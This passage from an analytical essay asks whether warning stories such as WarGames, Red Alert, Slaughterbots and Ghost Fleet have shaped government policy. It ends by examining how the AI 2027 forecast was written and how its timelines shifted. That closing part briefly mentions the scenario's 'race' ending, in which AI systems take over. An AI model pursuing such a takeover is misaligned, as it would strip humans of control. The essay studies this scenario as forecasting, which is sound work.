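The official also needs staff who can answer the question the story has raised, as Reagan's general did after *WarGames* and the experts Bill Clinton consulted did after he read *The Cobra Event*, a novel about a biological attack. Their answer can turn a vague worry into a proposal, or end the matter if they say the plot is impossible. Future experiments could measure this step by asking officials who have just read a warning story how likely they are to have a staffer prepare a brief on the threat, as Winett and colleagues asked legislators about the childcare policies.

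## Historical cases with and without a policy effect

Six well-known stories allow a rough comparison. Governments adopted a related measure after three: *WarGames*, the novel *Red Alert*, and *Rendezvous with Rama*, an Arthur C. Clarke novel whose fictional asteroid survey gave its name to a real one. The other three, *The Day After*, *Slaughterbots* and *A House of Dynamite*, had large audiences or were seen by officials, but their effects on policy are weak or disputed.

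### *WarGames* and the computer security directive

*WarGames* reached Ronald Reagan through Lawrence Lasker, one of its writers, who had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties. Lasker told MEL Magazine that shortly before the film opened he saw Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on the Santa Monica freeway, called her office the next day and arranged a screening at Camp David.

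*The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), an official White House log, confirms that the Reagans watched the film on Saturday 4 June 1983. It was their third film in three nights, after *Return of the Jedi* and *The Star Chamber*. Reagan did not mention the film in his own *Diary Entry* (1983) for that weekend, though he described a thunderstorm, a horse that had calmed down and a way of cooking steak on hot coals.

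The following Wednesday, Reagan met congressional leaders to discuss an economic summit and nuclear arms talks. In *Dark Territory*, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that Reagan put down his index cards, recounted the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Some legislators suppressed smiles. Vessey came back a week later and told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think".

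There is good evidence that Reagan asked the question. The log records his presence at the meeting, and his aide Mark Weinberg also recalled him raising the film with members of Congress. The evidence for Vessey's answer is thinner. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, says he drew on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library, but he does not say which of them supports Vessey's answer.

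It is also unclear what Reagan was asking. Weinberg, who was at the screening, wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that *WarGames* was the only film out of hundreds that he knew had affected Reagan's thinking, and that the danger of an accidental nuclear launch stayed with Reagan. On this account, the film reinforced a fear Reagan already had. Vessey, however, answered a question about computer break-ins. If Reagan meant to ask about accidental war, officials narrowed his question to the part they were ready to handle.

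#### The officials who already had a plan

Vessey could answer within a week because his staff passed the question to Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense who had been an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA). Kaplan reports that Latham knew the agency had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and assumed that other countries could learn to do the same to the United States.

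Latham was also an old friend of Willis Ware, the computer scientist who had described the dangers of networked computers in a 1967 paper. Ware had reassured Lasker and his co-writer that their plot was plausible, because officers at the real missile-warning centre sometimes left a telephone connection open to work from home at weekends. The film and the Pentagon's answer therefore came partly from the same small circle of experts, so the answer is less independent of the film than it looks.

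The government already had the beginnings of a policy. A 1977 presidential directive, PD-24, covered the protection of telecommunications, and in 1981 the Defense Department set up a computer security centre inside the NSA. But no presidential order had yet extended the telecommunications policy to computers.

The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a routing sheet attached to an early draft, shows how officials began revising the 1977 directive. A member of the National Security Council staff convened a small working group, which first met on 29 August 1983, twelve weeks after Reagan's question. Its members received a draft prepared by the NSA. The CIA official who filled in the sheet noted that adding computers had significantly changed the directive's scope, but he did not mention the film or the president's question.

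The dates and the decision to add computers, the subject of the film, both fit Kaplan's account that the question set off the process. The signed directive, as published by the White House, was also to deal first with computers connected to telecommunications networks, and the boy in the film gets in through such a connection. But anyone updating a telecommunications policy would probably have started with connected computers, and an agency with a new computer security centre had its own reasons to want a presidential mandate. The papers don't show when the NSA began its draft, and if it began before June, the film can't have prompted it.

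Real break-ins also make the film's effect harder to isolate. In 1983 a group of young hackers from Milwaukee, known as the 414s after their telephone area code, got into computers at several institutions, including the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. MuckRock's *414 hack of Los Alamos* (2019), a collection of records, includes a memo on unauthorised users dated 10 May, more than three weeks before the film opened. The press covered the case that summer. In November the NSA's director, Lincoln Faurer, told his staff in *Computer Security Within NSA* (1983) that the recent publicity made it an "opportune time" to reaffirm his commitment to the computer security mission. He named neither the hackers nor the film, but he may have had both in mind.

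Kingdon's theory describes this behaviour well. The NSA had a solution, and the publicity and the president's interest gave it a problem to attach the solution to. The film probably sped up the directive and brought the subject to a higher level of government than Ware had reached in sixteen years. It is uncertain whether officials would have written a similar directive without the film. A June 1983 memo ordering the revision and citing the president's question would be strong evidence that they would not have.

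#### The dispute over the NSA

The first objections came from inside the government. A second CIA paper, catalogued under 1963 but evidently written in September 1983, objected that the draft would give the NSA's director a dominant role in government computing. Under the 1977 directive he had been one of ten equal members of a committee. The paper argued that the NSA had shown no expertise in computer security, and proposed deleting his new title of national manager. The CIA's *Comparison of Proposed NSDO with PD-24* asked whether a military agency should have such a role, and suggested that the attorney general examine the question.

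Reagan signed the directive, NSDD-145, on 17 September 1984. It added the secretaries of state and the treasury and the attorney general to the steering group proposed in the early draft, but kept the NSA's director as national manager. It directed the government only to encourage, advise and, where appropriate, assist private companies. This is narrower than Kaplan's claim that it put the NSA in charge of securing all the country's computers, including private ones.

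The directive's main committee was formed, and Latham testified to Congress as its chairman, according to the House science committee's report on the Computer Security Act of 1987. MEL Magazine is wrong to report that privacy concerns prevented the committee from ever being formed.

The same report explains how the NSA lost much of its new authority. In October 1986 John Poindexter, the national security adviser, used the directive to issue a policy creating a category of "sensitive but unclassified" information. Civil liberties groups and engineers had already warned that such a category could restrict access to public information and scientific exchange. Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the policy in March 1987 after negotiating with congressional committees. The Computer Security Act, which became law on 8 January 1988, then gave a civilian body, the National Bureau of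 Standards, responsibility for protecting sensitive information in civilian systems, with technical advice from the NSA. President George H. W. Bush later signed a revised directive, *National Security Directive 42* (1990).

The directive does not seem to have made civilian computers much safer in its first years. In 1985 congressional auditors surveyed 25 systems in 17 civilian agencies and found every one vulnerable. Only two offered staff adequate security training. Witnesses also told Congress that employees with legitimate access were more likely to commit computer crimes than outsiders, such as the boy with a modem whom some officials pictured as the threat.

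Congress also passed the first federal computer crime law in October 1984. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) credits the film and reports that legislators watched clips from it at hearings. But Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a computer crime bill in 1977, and by late 1983 legislators also had the Milwaukee hackers to discuss. The film gave them a convenient example and perhaps some momentum.

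Nobody used *WarGames* to campaign for a directive. Walter Parkes, Lasker's co-writer, learned of the film's connection to the directive only when Kaplan interviewed him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Screenwriter Walter Parkes on how fiction can inspire change*. Parkes had spent years worrying that the film had made heroes of destructive hackers.

### *Red Alert* and the hotline

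Peter George, a former Royal Air Force officer, published *Red Alert* in 1958, at first under a pseudonym and as *Two Hours to Doom*. In the novel, an American general sends nuclear bombers to attack the Soviet Union without authority. He exploits a plan meant to allow retaliation if an attack has killed the country's leaders. The American and Soviet leaders have to believe each other and cooperate while the bombers are in the air.

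Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, admired the book's careful account of how an accidental war could start. He discussed it in "Meteors, Mischief, and War", a 1960 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He had no authority to give orders, but he knew people who did, and he later advised the Kennedy administration on arms control.

Schelling later credited the novel with making people in government more aware of the value of direct communication between the superpowers. Gerard Smith, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff in the late 1950s, also proposed a direct link, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the magazine *Parade*, pressed the idea on both candidates in the 1960 presidential election. Objections in the State Department, the armed forces and Moscow delayed the link.

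The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 removed most of those objections. The American government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offering terms for a settlement. On 20 June 1963, eight months after the crisis, the two governments signed an agreement to set up a hotline. The hotline carried typed messages, not speech, and the agreement did not need a Senate vote.

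Schelling's article shows that he took *Red Alert* seriously two years before the crisis, and the agreement and the delays that preceded it are documented. But the claim that the novel changed how officials thought about communication depends largely on Schelling's recollection. Without the novel, the crisis would still have shown both leaders how dangerous a twelve-hour delay was, and Smith's and Gorkin's proposals would still have existed. The novel may have made the idea familiar to a few people who could later support it.

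*Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's film based on the novel, often comes up in accounts of the hotline because it contains a famous telephone call between the two leaders. But it opened in January 1964, after the line was working.

### Spaceguard and the comet

*Rendezvous with Rama*, published in 1973, begins with an asteroid destroying cities in northern Italy in 2077. Governments respond by building Spaceguard, a system for finding dangerous objects before they arrive. The disaster takes up only a few pages, and most of the novel is about exploring an alien spacecraft that the system detects.

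Scientists had better reasons than Clarke's novel to take asteroid impacts seriously. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues published evidence that an asteroid had contributed to the extinction of the dinosaurs. In March 1989 an asteroid several hundred metres across passed the Earth at less than twice the distance of the Moon, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. Congress then asked NASA to study how to find such objects. In 1992 a workshop led by the astronomer David Morrison proposed a network of six telescopes. The participants called the plan the Spaceguard Survey and acknowledged in their report that the name came from Clarke.

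The link between Clarke's novel and the name is certain, which is unusual in this field, but the report establishes no other link. Morrison and his colleagues knew the book, but they based their case for the telescopes on craters, orbits and estimates of how often impacts happen, so an astronomer who had never heard of Clarke could have designed the same survey.

Funding was slow to arrive until July 1994, when fragments of Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter over about a week and left dark marks, some as large as the Earth. Astronomers had predicted the collisions more than a year in advance, so telescopes around the world were watching. While the fragments were still falling, the House science committee asked NASA for a plan to catalogue large near-Earth objects. In 1998 NASA set a goal of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids wider than one kilometre within ten years. In 2011,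 three years after the deadline, it announced that it had passed that figure.

Fiction may have helped again in 1998. NASA presented its goal at a congressional hearing in May, two weeks after the release of *Deep Impact*, a film about a comet heading for Earth. David Kirby told MEL Magazine that scientists who advised on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" that kept people from taking impacts seriously, and he credits such films with leading to public hearings. In March, however, astronomers had announced that a real asteroid might hit Earth in 2028. They withdrew the warning within about a day, but it had already been front-page news.

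The comet collision with Jupiter was close to an ideal focusing event for a writer of warning fiction. Most dangers have no harmless demonstration, but the collision showed, on a date everyone knew, that large impacts still happen, and it hurt nobody.

### *The Day After* and Reagan's diary

Reagan saw *The Day After* four months after *WarGames*, and his reaction to it is far better documented. On 10 October 1983, he wrote in his diary that he had watched a tape of it that morning at Camp David and that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". He did not know whether it would help opponents of nuclear weapons. He concluded that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war".

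People who credit the film with changing Reagan's policy tend to quote only the first remark. Gizmodo Australia goes to the other extreme and argues that the film convinced him his tough policy was right. The entry supports a more modest reading, in which a frightening film strengthened Reagan's existing desire to prevent nuclear war and his existing belief that strong nuclear forces were the way to do it.

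His next decisions fit that reading. The United States began deploying new nuclear missiles in Western Europe in November 1983, within days of the broadcast, as NATO had planned since 1979. Reagan did take a more conciliatory tone in a speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984. In 1987, he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating the new missiles and their Soviet counterparts.

Soviet fear of a NATO attack is a strong rival explanation for the conciliatory speech. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and some Soviet officials seem to have feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack. The Heritage Foundation's *"1983" and "The Brink" Review* quotes Reagan's diary for 18 November, in which he called the Soviets "paranoid about being attacked" and thought the United States should tell them it had no such intention. Documents published by the National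 Security Archive (2013) show that he considered later intelligence on the same subject and wanted to discuss it with Soviet leaders in person. Reagan gives a reason for talking to Moscow in these records, but not in the October entry.

According to a popular anecdote, Reagan sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram after a summit with Gorbachev to thank him for his part in it. Meyer later called the telegram a myth.

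The strength of an official's feelings about a film is evidently a poor guide to whether it will affect policy. *The Day After* has the best evidence of an emotional effect on a president but little evidence of an effect on policy, and the policy Reagan associated with it was already in place. The influence of *WarGames* can be traced into government through a question Reagan asked after seeing it, which a general had to answer, even though his diary for that weekend doesn't mention the film.

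### *Slaughterbots* and the talks on autonomous weapons

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, made the short film *Slaughterbots* with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The film opens with an executive presenting a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the target's head. Unknown attackers then use swarms of the drones to kill politicians and students. Russell appears at the end to say there is still time to prevent such weapons.

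Campaigners showed the film in Geneva in November 2017, when a group of government experts held its first formal meeting on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Few warning stories have been released at a better time or to a more relevant audience. The film's makers also proposed a remedy, a treaty banning the weapons, which an international campaign had been seeking since 2013.

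Experts disagreed about the mechanism. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write American policy on autonomous weapons, accepted that someone could build a small armed drone, but he doubted that governments would mass-produce them to kill civilians and thought defenders would probably develop countermeasures. Russell and several colleagues replied that existing defences against swarms were poor and that manufacturers were already moving in this direction. The dispute was about how governments and armies would behave, which is harder to check than a technical fact such as whether a computer has an open telephone line.

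The expert group agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 and 2024 large majorities in the UN General Assembly voted for resolutions on autonomous weapons, and the secretary-general called for a treaty by 2026. By the end of 2025 the Geneva talks had produced no binding agreement. The group's mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference scheduled for November 2026, nine years after formal talks began.

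The group works by consensus, so any single government can block an agreement. Russia and the United States, among others, have opposed a new treaty. After 2022, the war in Ukraine made small attack drones familiar, but it also increased many armies' interest in them. Real events therefore did not help the warning as they had helped *Red Alert* and Spaceguard.

*Slaughterbots* may have helped campaigners recruit supporters or persuaded some smaller states to back a ban. But autonomous weapons were on the diplomatic agenda before the film existed, and it did not persuade the governments that mattered most.

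### *A House of Dynamite* and missile defence

Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite* reached cinemas and then Netflix in October 2025. In the film, a single nuclear missile from an unknown attacker is heading for Chicago. The military fires two interceptors, which an official says have about a 61 per cent chance of success, and both fail. The president has a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate, and the film ends without revealing his decision.

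Bloomberg reported that the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the real interceptors, prepared an internal memo to help its leaders respond to the film. In it, the agency argued that newer interceptors had hit their targets in every test for more than a decade. Critics of the system replied that there had been only four such tests since 2014, under conditions the agency controlled. A little under 60 per cent of all the system's intercept tests have succeeded, which is close to the film's figure.

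The two sides' figures covered different periods, and neither is the chance of stopping a real attack. If each interceptor had a 61 per cent chance of hitting its target and their failures were unrelated, two would both miss about 15 per cent of the time (0.39 × 0.39). But their failures may well be related, because a decoy or a design fault could defeat both.

The memo is clear evidence of policy uptake at the lowest level, since officials took the film seriously enough to prepare a rebuttal. The film is unlikely to have set the direction of policy, because President Donald Trump had ordered a much larger missile defence system, later named Golden Dome, in January 2025, nine months before the film's release. Congress had approved about $25 billion for the system that summer.

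*A House of Dynamite* has the same ambiguity as *The Day After*. A viewer can conclude that missile defence is a waste of money, that the country needs far more of it, or that only reducing nuclear weapons would help. Bigelow has said that she wants fewer nuclear weapons, but a supporter of Golden Dome could show the same scenes to argue for more interceptors.

### Comparing the cases

The table shows each story's scores on the four conditions and on politics. Timing counts as good if the official or adviser encountered the story soon after a change of administration or a real incident of the kind depicted, or when a relevant decision or negotiation was already scheduled.

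| Story | Elite reader | Timing | Concrete mechanism | Actionable remedy | Politics | Policy uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* | Yes, Reagan | Partly: break-ins had begun but were not yet public | Yes | Not in the film, but the NSA had one | Favourable at first; Congress objected later | A directive, partly reversed |
| *Red Alert* | Yes, Schelling | No: the crisis came later | Yes | Others had already proposed a hotline | Favourable after the crisis | A hotline, with the novel's share uncertain |
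| *Rendezvous with Rama* | Partly: scientists advising NASA | No: the comet came 21 years later | Yes | Yes, a survey | Low cost and little opposition | A survey, to which the novel gave its name |
| *The Day After* | Yes, Reagan | Yes: missile deployment was weeks away | Partly: it shows the effects of war more fully than the causes | None in the film | Unfavourable to any change of course | Attention, with no decision traced to it |
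| *Slaughterbots* | Partly: diplomats at the talks | Yes: the first formal meeting | Yes, but disputed | Yes, but it needs consensus | Unfavourable: major powers opposed a treaty | No binding agreement by the end of 2025 |
| *A House of Dynamite* | Partly: the Missile Defense Agency | Yes: a new administration | Yes, but disputed | None in the film | Unfavourable to cuts in missile defence | Attention and a rebuttal |

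Reaching an elite audience does not distinguish the cases that affected policy from those that did not. The most useful comparison in the table is between *WarGames* and *The Day After*, because Reagan watched both films about nuclear war in the same year. He reacted more strongly to *The Day After*, which had less traceable effect on policy. The effects differed because of what officials could offer him afterwards. The NSA wanted a computer security directive, and nobody senior was committed to leaving computers unprotected. Treating *The Day After* as an argument for disarmament would have meant abandoning a missile deployment that Reagan and his allies had defended for years.

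With timing scored this way, the cases count against the third prediction drawn from Kingdon's theory, that decisions would be more common when an official encountered the story soon after an incident or a change of administration. All three stories with weak results arrived at good moments. *Red Alert* and *Rendezvous with Rama* arrived years too early, but their ideas were still around when a crisis and a comet made governments want them. Events after a story appeared seem to have mattered more than events before it.

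Every story had at least part of a mechanism, so having one doesn't distinguish the cases with a policy effect from those without one either. The experts who checked the mechanisms responded differently. Latham confirmed the danger in *WarGames*, while the Missile Defense Agency disputed the danger in *A House of Dynamite*. Each may have been sincere, but Latham's former agency stood to gain authority if the president was worried, and the Missile Defense Agency stood to lose credibility. A mechanism that an expert can check helps a story less if the result would embarrass the expert's employer.

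A story could affect policy without proposing a remedy, and proposing one was not enough to secure it. *WarGames* influenced policy without calling for a directive, while *Slaughterbots* clearly demanded a treaty that did not follow. In all three successful cases, though, people in or near government had already proposed measures similar to those adopted, as the theory predicts. The measures were also cheap by the standards of defence spending, and the executive branch could adopt them without a new law. A worldwide ban on a type of weapon is much harder to obtain.

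The politics column separates the groups most clearly, but it is also the easiest to fill in with hindsight. A stricter test is whether anyone able to block the measure had publicly opposed it before the story appeared. The measures linked to *The Day After*, *Slaughterbots* and *A House of Dynamite* all had such opponents from the start, while those linked to *WarGames* and *Rendezvous with Rama* had almost none. *Red Alert* is the exception, because the hotline had opponents on both sides until the missile crisis.

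Six famous cases can't establish much more than this. Adding other familiar successes, such as *The Cobra Event* or the science-fiction writers who advised Reagan on missile defence, would make the first group larger but no more representative. The second group is also unusual, since most warning stories that fail never reach a president or a UN meeting. The cases do show that a story can have a powerful viewer, a good release date and a detailed plot without changing policy. They don't show whether a story with no reader in or near government could change policy, because the table contains no such story.

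## Novels, forecast-style scenarios and exercises compared

All six of those stories were novels or films. With a forecast-style scenario, an official can also check the dates and sources. In a tabletop exercise, the official has to make the decisions, often before feeling ready.

### Hackett's war of 1985

Sir John Hackett, a retired British general who had commanded NATO's Northern Army Group, published *The Third World War* in 1978. The book is part novel, part forecast. Kirkus Reviews described it as a "future history" of a short war in 1985, told as if from 1987, with professional detail and little drama. It sold three million copies, according to the historian Adam Seipp in War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College. At least two American presidents read it, and Reagan spoke of how much it had influenced his thinking.

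Hackett's papers show that officials also influenced the book. He and a group of hawkish defence thinkers first planned a story in which Soviet-led forces quickly overran NATO and took Bonn, and the Americans had to invade the continent two years later. Serving and recently retired NATO officers told him privately that this was hopelessly pessimistic and bad for civilian morale. If even a well-prepared alliance could not defend West Germany, they argued, its members would have little reason to keep funding it. Hackett scrapped much of the manuscript. In the published version, NATO has rearmed in time and holds its ground, each side destroys one city with a nuclear weapon, and the Soviet Union collapses. He explained in a letter that a cautionary tale should make children behave better, and fails if it only makes them "pee in their beds with fright".

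William DePuy, the general in charge of the US Army's training and doctrine, sent Hackett dozens of pages on how American forces would fight. Seipp says DePuy's hopes for the army went into the novel almost directly. Some of the people the book might have persuaded had therefore helped to write it. The novel probably won support for a remedy that was already under way, since NATO's members had agreed in 1977 to aim for yearly increases of 3 per cent in defence spending.

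The detail in Hackett's scenario did not determine what lesson readers drew from it. The military historian Michael Howard pointed out in a review that, on Hackett's own account, even a much stronger West would fail to deter an attack and would delay the use of nuclear weapons by only a couple of weeks.

The absence of war in 1985 did little to discredit Hackett's warning, because an author can always reply that people listened. Michaels (2016), in *General Sir John Hackett’s The Third World War*, argues that scenarios of future wars rarely come true as written because nobody can calculate how so many political, technical and human factors will interact. His study of the drafts, *Revisiting General Sir John Hackett’s The Third World War*, found that key assumptions changed considerably during the writing. Hackett had considered several versions of the war besides the one that readers found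 so convincing.

Novels can gain authority without giving readers anything to check. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Fiction for a future war*, Dan Quayle, George H. W. Bush's vice president, said of Tom Clancy's thrillers that "they're read as the real thing".

### *Ghost Fleet* and fiction written to order

P. W. Singer, a defence analyst, and August Cole, a former defence reporter, began work on *Ghost Fleet* in 2012. Singer recalls in War on the Rocks' *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later* (2025) that most American security experts were then focused on terrorism and insurgency, and that many believed China could become a partner. He and Cole chose fiction to reach leaders who could influence future wars, according to Discover's *Ghost Fleet's Fiction Aims to Shape Minds on Future Wars*. In the novel, published in 2015, China cripples American satellites and ships in a surprise attack and occupies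 Hawaii. More than 20 pages of notes document the real technology behind the plot.

New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military* reports that the book's authors have publicly said it prompted three government investigations into military vulnerabilities, changes in training, and a $3.6 billion programme of uncrewed ships named after the book. The *Proven Impact* page of their company, Useful Fiction, also lists briefings in the White House Situation Room and a place on the official reading list of every US military service.

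These claims come from people who sell the method. Reading lists and briefings are good evidence of attention. An investigation would reach the third rung of the ladder of policy uptake if documents showed that the novel had prompted it. The ship programme is weaker evidence than its budget suggests. Its name may not come from the novel, since sailors were calling mothballed ships a ghost fleet long before it was published, and even a name borrowed from fiction proves little about the policy, as with Spaceguard.

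Jacobsen, a US Air Force colonel, gives a more independent assessment in *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction*. He thinks the novel's greatest contribution may have been to popularise the idea that war with China was possible, but adds that people in Washington were already pushing for a shift to the Pacific.

Jacobsen also finds *Ghost Fleet* poorly suited to thinking about strategy. It replaces the Chinese Communist Party with an invented regime, so the authors never have to work out what the real one would want. The risk of nuclear escalation is almost absent, and an advanced naval gun turns the decisive battle. Two later novels about such a war, *2034* and *White Sun War*, take strategy more seriously, but in all three cyberweapons work like magic and only a contrived event can end the fighting. An official who absorbed the plot of *Ghost Fleet* might conclude that the navy needs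 better guns and never ask how such a war would end. Jacobsen objects that novelists who try to influence policy can still excuse a bad mistake by saying it is just fiction.

Armed forces now commission stories as well as reading them. The company Useful Fiction, founded in 2021, has worked with more than 50 organisations. The list in Singer's *Useful Fiction* includes stories for Britain's defence science laboratory in 2023 and one for US Special Operations Command in June 2026. The company's evidence of success is mainly testimonials, including one from Jacobsen. The testimonials show that clients enjoyed the work, but nobody compared officers who read a story with officers who read the same research as a report.

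The scenario that Singer and Cole wrote for the 2020 report of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission fits Kingdon's theory especially well, because it was added to recommendations that already existed. Congress had set up the commission to propose a cybersecurity strategy. Mike Gallagher, its co-chairman, said the scenario was meant to show readers what could happen if the government ignored the recommendations. Congress enacted many of them within a year, but four members of Congress sat on the commission and could have promoted them without any fiction.

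When an official body pays for a story, it guarantees an elite reader, but it also chooses the threat and may prefer a plot in which it provides the solution. In 2019 the French armed forces ministry started the Red Team, a programme in which science fiction writers, artists and scientists imagine future threats. Sangar (2025), in *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting*, describes one of its scenarios, in which people retreat into closed virtual communities, civilian institutions are powerless, and the army reunites the country. He argues that such stories suggest that only the military can deal with the future. The ministry keeps some scenarios secret, but a book of the public ones became a bestseller, so the programme is partly public relations, whatever it does for military planning. *The French army's Red Team program* raises a more practical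 doubt about whether science fiction, with its frequent use of paradox, suits an organisation that values efficiency.

### Making officials decide

In June 1983, the month Reagan saw *WarGames*, the Pentagon held a secret war game called Proud Prophet. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, and General Vessey took part, so the people who would have carried out American plans were testing them. In the game, limited nuclear strikes meant to make the Soviet side stop led to an all-out exchange that killed hundreds of millions. The political scientist Paul Bracken credits the game with turning officials against limited nuclear war. That claim rests largely on his account, and officials had many other reasons to fear nuclear war that year. Still, the players could not dismiss the outcome as a novelist's invention, because they had made the decisions that led to it.

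The most relevant experimental evidence comes from Ashkinaze and colleagues, who found that personalised stories made a risk feel closer than an expert's story did. But their participants were members of the public, who did not have to debate the risk with colleagues or give orders, as policymakers do.

The value of an exercise depends on how honestly its organisers run it. In Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank much of the US fleet. The organisers then restored the ships and restricted what he could do. Hackett's military friends had done something similar to his first draft. Exercises also reach far fewer people than a bestseller does. Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, had only about a dozen main players.

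The forms can be combined. The French Red Team's writers would also play hostile states and terrorists in role-playing games, according to ITPro's *French army will employ sci-fi writers to predict cyber threats*. Researchers in Berkeley had AI experts and others play through possible futures and used what happened to write a forecast.

### How the authors wrote *AI 2027*

That forecast was *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published online on 3 April. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in a public dispute in 2024, wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an outstanding record in competitions, and with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who had worked on AI policy. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable.

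AI 2027 began with a draft about the period up to mid-2025. Its writers then asked what would probably follow, and repeated this until they reached an ending, before discarding the draft and starting again. The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Supplements on the website set out the research, including a model of when AI would outperform the best programmers and a study of what goals future systems might have.

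In "AI 2027", an invented company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that speed up AI research itself, and China steals the leading one. The "race" ending, written first, leads to an AI takeover. The "slowdown" ending was added to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same beginning. "AI 2027" states that neither ending is a recommendation and that its goal is predictive accuracy.

Much of AI 2027 is specific enough to check. For example, it puts the computing used to train OpenBrain's first major system at 4 × 10²⁷ operations, 200 times its figure for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Its authors offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios and gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. They counted almost a million visitors to the website within weeks.

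### The changing dates

The year in the title caused trouble because it was no longer its writers' median estimate when the scenario appeared. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, said that Kokotajlo's median for when AI research takes off had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. Other team members' medians were in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year and, Alexander admitted, because changing it would have been annoying.

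The most likely year and the median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10 per cent chance of happening in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, and spreads the other 45 per cent over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the event has only a 30 per cent chance of happening by the end of that year. The median is 2029, when the cumulative chance passes 50 per cent.

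In 2025 progress seemed somewhat slower than the authors had expected, and they moved their estimates later. On 22 November they added a note to the website saying they did not know exactly when human-level AI would arrive. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic, reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry and felt misled.

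Marcus had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" when it came out. He thought events could conceivably go that way but were far more likely to go another way. The authors largely agree. Kokotajlo told Collier that a complete story is much less likely to be true than a few narrow predictions (*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, 2026). They disagree with Marcus about whether officials should take such a story seriously. Marcus thinks it spreads fear and helps AI companies raise money by making their products seem close to human-level intelligence. His point about fiction is stronger for the later parts of the story, where the authors had few trends to extend, than for the near future.

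Newspapers then exaggerated the change. On 27 January, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several reports, including one in the *Guardian*, had compared the year they had previously considered most likely with figures from a new model. They accepted some of the blame because they had not displayed their old medians prominently.

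In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) moved both men's medians back towards earlier dates, by a year and a half or more, because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) reported slightly shorter estimates again. The milestones in the table differ, so the January estimates are directly comparable only with April's, and the August estimates only with November's.

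| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI research takes off | 2028 | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
| January 2026 | A company would rather lay off all its human programmers than give up AI for programming | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo |
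| November 2026 | The same | 2027 | 2027 |

The November figures come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on the 10th, and assume that nobody deliberately slows development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main reason was a report on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, a level the scenario had not reached until five months later.

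Their own forecasting model had done badly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of such an acceleration by November below 4 per cent. They acknowledged this and offered possible explanations. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected reactions to the new dates, many of them sceptical.

An official who dismissed the scenario because of headlines in late 2025 would have had to reconsider within a year. Marcus had written that human-level AI was definitely not coming in Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. The evidence from 2026 doesn't support that certainty, though it doesn't prove the authors' latest dates right either.

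### Checking the story against events

The AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 in a post on 12 February 2026, and later estimated that real events were moving at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI programmers better than any human enter wide use inside the leading company in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, this would take about 35 months (23 ÷ 0.65) and happen in March 2028.

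In April 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch published *AI 2027 Update*, which compared the scenario with the news. FutureSearch had contributed to the original research, but its estimates were more cautious than the scenario's dates. Its reviewer, who had found the scenario far-fetched in 2025, now found several parts uncomfortably close to events.

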